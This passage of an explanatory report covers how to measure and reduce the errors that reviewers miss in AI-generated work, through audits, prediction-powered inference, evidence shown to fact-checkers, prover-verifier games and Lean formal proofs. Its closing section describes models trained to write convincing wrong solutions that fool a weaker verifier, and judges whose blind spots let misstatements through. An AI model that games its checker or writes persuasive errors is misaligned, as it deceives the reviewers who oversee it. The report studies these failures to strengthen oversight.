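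The auditor has to weight each group's results by its share of the claims, here 80% and 20%. Pooling the 300 checks without weights would put the error rate at about 5%, more than twice the true figure. Misjudging which claims are easy to check makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the auditor samples at random within each group and uses the right weights.

### Combining an audit with ordinary review

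Expert checks are expensive, while the ordinary reviewer has often judged thousands of claims already. Statisticians have long used *double sampling* to combine a cheap measurement of everything with an accurate measurement of a random part. *Prediction-powered inference* is a recent form of this idea, in which the cheap measurements usually come from a machine. To estimate an error rate, it starts with the share of all claims that the reviewer flagged and adds a correction from the audit:

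error rate = share flagged overall + (share wrong in the audit − share flagged in the audit).

Suppose a reviewer flags 8% of 100,000 claims as wrong. In a random audit of 500 of the 100,000, 10.4% are wrong and the reviewer had flagged 8.2%. Adding the difference of 2.2 percentage points to the original 8% gives an estimated error rate of 10.2%. The audit compares the reviewer's flags with the truth on this model's own output, so the estimate doesn't rely on planted errors resembling natural ones or on a catch rate carrying over from another model. The audited claims do have to be a random sample of that output. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if they come from a source with a different error rate, so an audit of last year's model can't be used to correct the estimate for this year's.

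An extension called PPI++ also adjusts how much the reviewer's verdicts count. It uses

error rate = share wrong in the audit + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the audit),

where λ is close to 1 for a very good reviewer and close to 0 for one whose verdicts carry little information. Fiedler gives a formula for the best weight, which in this report's notation is λ = e(1 − e)(d − f) / (q(1 − q)). The table applies it to the three invented models A, B and C and the reviewer who checked them all, assuming that the reviewer has judged far more claims than the auditor.

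| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight for the reviewer's verdicts (λ) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Audited claims needed to match a plain audit of 1,000 | 540 | 890 | 980 |

The reviewer's verdicts nearly halve the size of the audit that model A needs, but they save almost nothing for model C, whose errors are all subtle. PPI++ then rightly relies almost entirely on the audit, so the verdicts do little to reduce the auditing needed to measure errors that the reviewer can't detect.

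In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly placed Gemma ahead of Qwen, but estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 5. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges for estimating how often people preferred one model's response to another's. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using the same human labels without a judge. The strongest judges came closer, and on an easier benchmark even a small model was accurate enough as the judge.

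### When nobody knows the right answer

Every audit needs ground truth, and for some claims nobody has any. Researchers then have to find similar claims whose answers they can learn.

One way to count the errors reviewers missed is to wait for them to surface. Briand and colleagues could test capture–recapture on NASA documents because later stages of the software projects had revealed the defects. This method misses any defect that never caused trouble. In alignment research, waiting may also mean releasing a dangerous system, so Bowkis and colleagues look for other tests.

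One proposal is to use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers would give an AI agent the notes and code from partway through a project, let it continue, and compare its conclusions with the published result. The agent can't have memorised the answer, but the supply of such projects shrinks with every newer model. Using an older model makes more projects available, though its errors may be easier to catch than those of the model people want to use. The published result could also be wrong, particularly in a field where people's judgement is unreliable.

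The other substitute that Bowkis and colleagues suggest is to test reviewers on questions that they cannot judge but experts can. Researchers can then measure how many errors the reviewers miss and whether a new way of reviewing helps. Applying the result to experts who face questions beyond their own ability assumes that a gap in ability has the same effect at a higher level. Researchers could partly test this assumption by comparing what share of the errors beginners, advanced students and specialists catch on the same questions.

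They also propose having one AI agent hide errors in a collection of research while a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This is another form of error planting, and a capable agent might plant subtler errors than a person would. But a mistake designed to deceive reviewers may not resemble one a model makes by accident.

Even a well-designed audit can end with claims that nobody can settle. Suppose an auditor samples 300 accepted claims, confirms 240 and can't decide about the other 60. Leaving out the 60 gives an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate, but that limit applies only to claims the auditor can settle. If all 60 were wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 20%.

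## Can model outputs be made easier to check?

An audit can show how many errors reviewers miss, but it doesn't help them miss fewer. To do that, developers can try to change what reviewers see, which is a different aim from making the model more accurate. For every 1,000 claims checked, the reviewer of the invented model B accepts 65 wrong ones. Halving either the model's error rate or the reviewer's miss rate (from 65% to 32.5%) would halve that number. But only the lower miss rate would make the reviewer's approval better evidence that a claim is correct, by raising the likelihood ratio of a pass from about 1.5 to 2.9.

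### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues kept each model's answers and changed only the justifications, so the error rate stayed the same. Any difference therefore came from how well the reviewers, again small AI models, judged the answers.

Three of the rewrites changed only the style. One split the reasoning into numbered steps, one made the language more formal and precise, and one cut repetition and filler. On school arithmetic, all three lowered the balanced verifiability score (the reviewers' accuracy averaged over the four kinds of case) for every model, by up to 0.080. On the other benchmarks, the changes ranged from −0.017 to +0.043. Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting each model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. This raised the score by less than 0.02 in most settings, and hedging every answer usually worked at least as well, because the models' confidence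 was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong.

Two other rewrites add information. *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares the answer with several alternatives, then rewrites the justification to show where the answers disagree. *Oracle-rephrase* splits the justification into claims, has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one, and adds a note beside any claim that the model judged wrong or could not verify.

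The table shows some of the largest changes in either direction, again on the rough assumption of evenly split cells.

| Rewrite | Model and benchmark | Wrong answers caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified style | Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic | 67% → 59% | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | OLMo2-7B, school arithmetic | 65% → 74% | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | Tulu 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 66% → 49% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
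| Oracle-rephrase | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 49% → 66% | 1.5 → 2.3 |

Changing an answer's style adds no evidence about whether the answer is right. At best it helps a reader find a flaw already in the text, and tidying may remove the clue that would have exposed the flaw. People might gain more from a clear layout than AI reviewers do, because people skim and get tired. Zhu and colleagues' result on style may hold only for AI reviewers, since they cite a study by Runtao Zhou and others in which more readable formats helped people find errors.

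Comparing several answers provides useful evidence when the model makes a mistake only occasionally. If a model gets a sum right four times in five, a wrong answer will disagree with most of the alternatives. Reflect-and-rephrase raised the score for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. But if the model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it nine times in ten, the comparison makes the wrong answer look well supported. On TruthfulQA, where such mistakes are common, the method made reviewers worse at catching wrong answers from every model.

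Oracle-rephrase improved the score for all three models on both factual benchmarks, by 0.026 to 0.086. But the reader has to trust the stronger model's verdicts instead of the original justification. A stronger model was easy to find here because the answers came from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Developers of the most capable model have no stronger one to use, and anyone who has one could ask it the question directly.

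### Evidence without a verdict

A checker can also search for outside sources and leave the judgement to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work people should see. Careful human raters had labelled 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

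The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people without help were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better, so Jain and colleagues concentrated on those. They divided paid raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

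Raters judged the 280 sentences correctly 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the search results and quotations. Only this form of help made a significant difference. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, seeing the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without them and 64.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

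Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (84% to 86% accuracy), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had the same drawback. Search results without selected quotations made little difference either way, and so did a debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts.

Readers can copy a verdict, but a quotation helps them only if they compare it with the sentence. The quotations may also have been sound in some cases where the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. Readers no longer check the search, because although the system guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, the AI chose which ones to show. Quotations can also mislead, since the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support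 a wrong one.

A model that offers alternative answers is still giving a verdict, but a weaker one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

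The size of the benefit from quotations is uncertain. Weighting the unaided figures of 71.3% and 61.5% by the fact-checker's accuracy gives about 67%, not the overall 69.3%. Accuracy here also isn't the share of mistakes caught, because it includes cases where the fact-checker had wrongly doubted a true sentence.

The benefit also didn't last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than working alone. An organisation that gives its reviewers this kind of help would need to keep testing whether it works.

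### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can train a model to write justifications that a weaker reader can check, instead of repairing them afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human evaluators with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these as on less heavily optimised ones. So training can lower a model's error rate while making review less reliable, even if no person rates its answers.

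Their remedy uses a strong model, the *prover*, and a weak one, the *verifier*, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round has the same steps:

1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions from the prover and use the known answers to train the verifier to tell them apart.
2. They train the prover in two roles. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
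3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore tends to fail in the next. At the ideal end point, the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (*completeness*), and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted (*soundness*). Soundness makes the verifier's miss rate zero, even for errors designed to deceive it.

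By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate, and people could judge its solutions about as well as they could at the start. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that writing for a small model also helped human readers. They reported the evaluators' overall accuracy, but not the share of the helpful prover's mistakes that the evaluators caught. The method was also sensitive to the verifier's size. A verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

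Training with the game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss called the *legibility tax*. The model trained with the game was right about 60% of the time, and the one trained only for correctness about 80%. Before review, the odds that an answer is right are therefore 1.5 to 1 for the checkable model and 4 to 1 for the other. For the two models' accepted answers to be equally reliable, a pass would need a likelihood ratio about 2.7 times as high for the checkable model.

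Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. They train the first, the solver, only for correct answers and then stop training it. The second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translator's versions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

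The translator is as likely to preserve a wrong answer as a right one. About 43% of its answers were wrong, so the method is useful only if readers can spot errors more easily in its solutions than in the solver's originals. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They observed only that the translator's solutions became shorter and more structured. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes alone didn't reliably help AI reviewers.

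### Proofs that a computer checks

For some work, a program can check the whole derivation. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows. The kernel effectively never misses a faulty step, however long the proof is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude proved that theorem in 11 days with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could review that much by reading it, but a person can still read the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

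As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives as an example the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. If the Lean translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. Nobody can then prove it, and the failure may reveal the mistake. But the paper also warns about statements that put "there is" and "for every" in the wrong order. The theorem says that some point x has a value at least as large as the value at every point y. The reversed version, "for every y there is an x with a value at least as large", is trivially true because x can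 be y, so a prover will prove it immediately and the kernel will accept the proof.

Proof checking also catches some kinds of mistakes more reliably than others. It catches a misstatement that makes a theorem false, but not one that leaves the theorem provable.

The translation can also hide an error in the original claim. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term *silent correction* for cases where a false statement is translated into a true formal one. A user who wants to check a model's claim would then get a valid proof of a different claim. Even statements taken from textbooks can be faulty. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost context during extraction.

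Whether formal proof makes accepted work more reliable depends on how many misstatements it introduces and how many of them people miss. Suppose 10% of a model's ordinary proofs are faulty and reviewers miss half of those, so 5% of all proofs are faulty and accepted. The proof checker's kernel would reject these. But if 4% of the formal statements are provable but misstate the intended claim, and reviewers miss half of those too, 2% of the results are still misleading. If reviewers stop reading the statements because a computer has checked the proofs, the figure rises to 4%.

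### Proving that software won't crash

Misstatement is less of a problem when the property to prove is simple. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They show only that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

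Almost every program should satisfy that requirement, so people can review the wording once and reuse it for other programs. But it covers only one kind of mistake. A library that decoded every picture upside down could still pass. To rule that out, somebody would have to write down what correct decoding is, then do the same for every other function users rely on.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing such specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proof work. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of service, so they have an interest in the claim. They also think the method is valuable well before a full proof is finished. Their example is a developer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a piece of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. A developer can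 confirm each bug separately, without trusting the whole specification.

The cryptography company Succinct had similar difficulty with specifications when it used Claude to verify the mathematics of its system VEIL. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the part the team had to trust had weakened one of the theorems. Claude had still proved the stronger version stated in the team's paper, though the weaker one would have been easier to prove. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the formal material easier to audit, so layout can matter to people, at least when the alternative is reading raw Lean code.

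### When the checker becomes the target

Training that rewards approval favours whatever errors the judge overlooks, whether the judge is a person or an AI verifier. Kirchner and colleagues showed this by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, not for being right. They counted the attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of the game. Those a hundredth of its size resisted every attack the researchers tried after the initial round, although a longer attack might have succeeded.

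The full game counters this problem by using known answers to decide whether a convincing solution earns the prover a reward or a penalty, and to train the verifier on the errors that fooled it. Such answers exist for school mathematics but not for most of the research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Without known answers, the game would turn back into training for approval.

The game also deliberately produces subtle errors. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound but had a single flaw, such as a phrase wrongly turned into an equation. Human evaluators became less accurate at judging them, though Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the human test had design flaws. Nobody would offer users the sneaky prover, but it is the same model as the helpful one with a different instruction, so the training teaches that model to write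 convincing mistakes.

Kim and Lee's method has a related weakness, because the translator must present the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of their game, the translator then gets a higher reward for convincing the verifier, and only the verifier's skill prevents the error from getting through. The reward in their experiment does penalise persuasive versions of a wrong answer. But they compared four versions at a time, and under their formula the most persuasive loses at most about 1.7 points, while any version less persuasive than average loses 2. Training would therefore still favour a fairly convincing version of a wrong answer over an unconvincing one.

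The Lean kernel is a much safer target, since it rejects faulty proofs. The problem can return when a model also writes the formal statement. According to *SemantEq* (2026), some translation systems use a language model to judge whether a formal statement is faithful to the original, and use those judgements to train the translator or filter its output. The misstatements that remain will tend to be ones the judge accepts, and each may reach a human reader with a valid proof attached.
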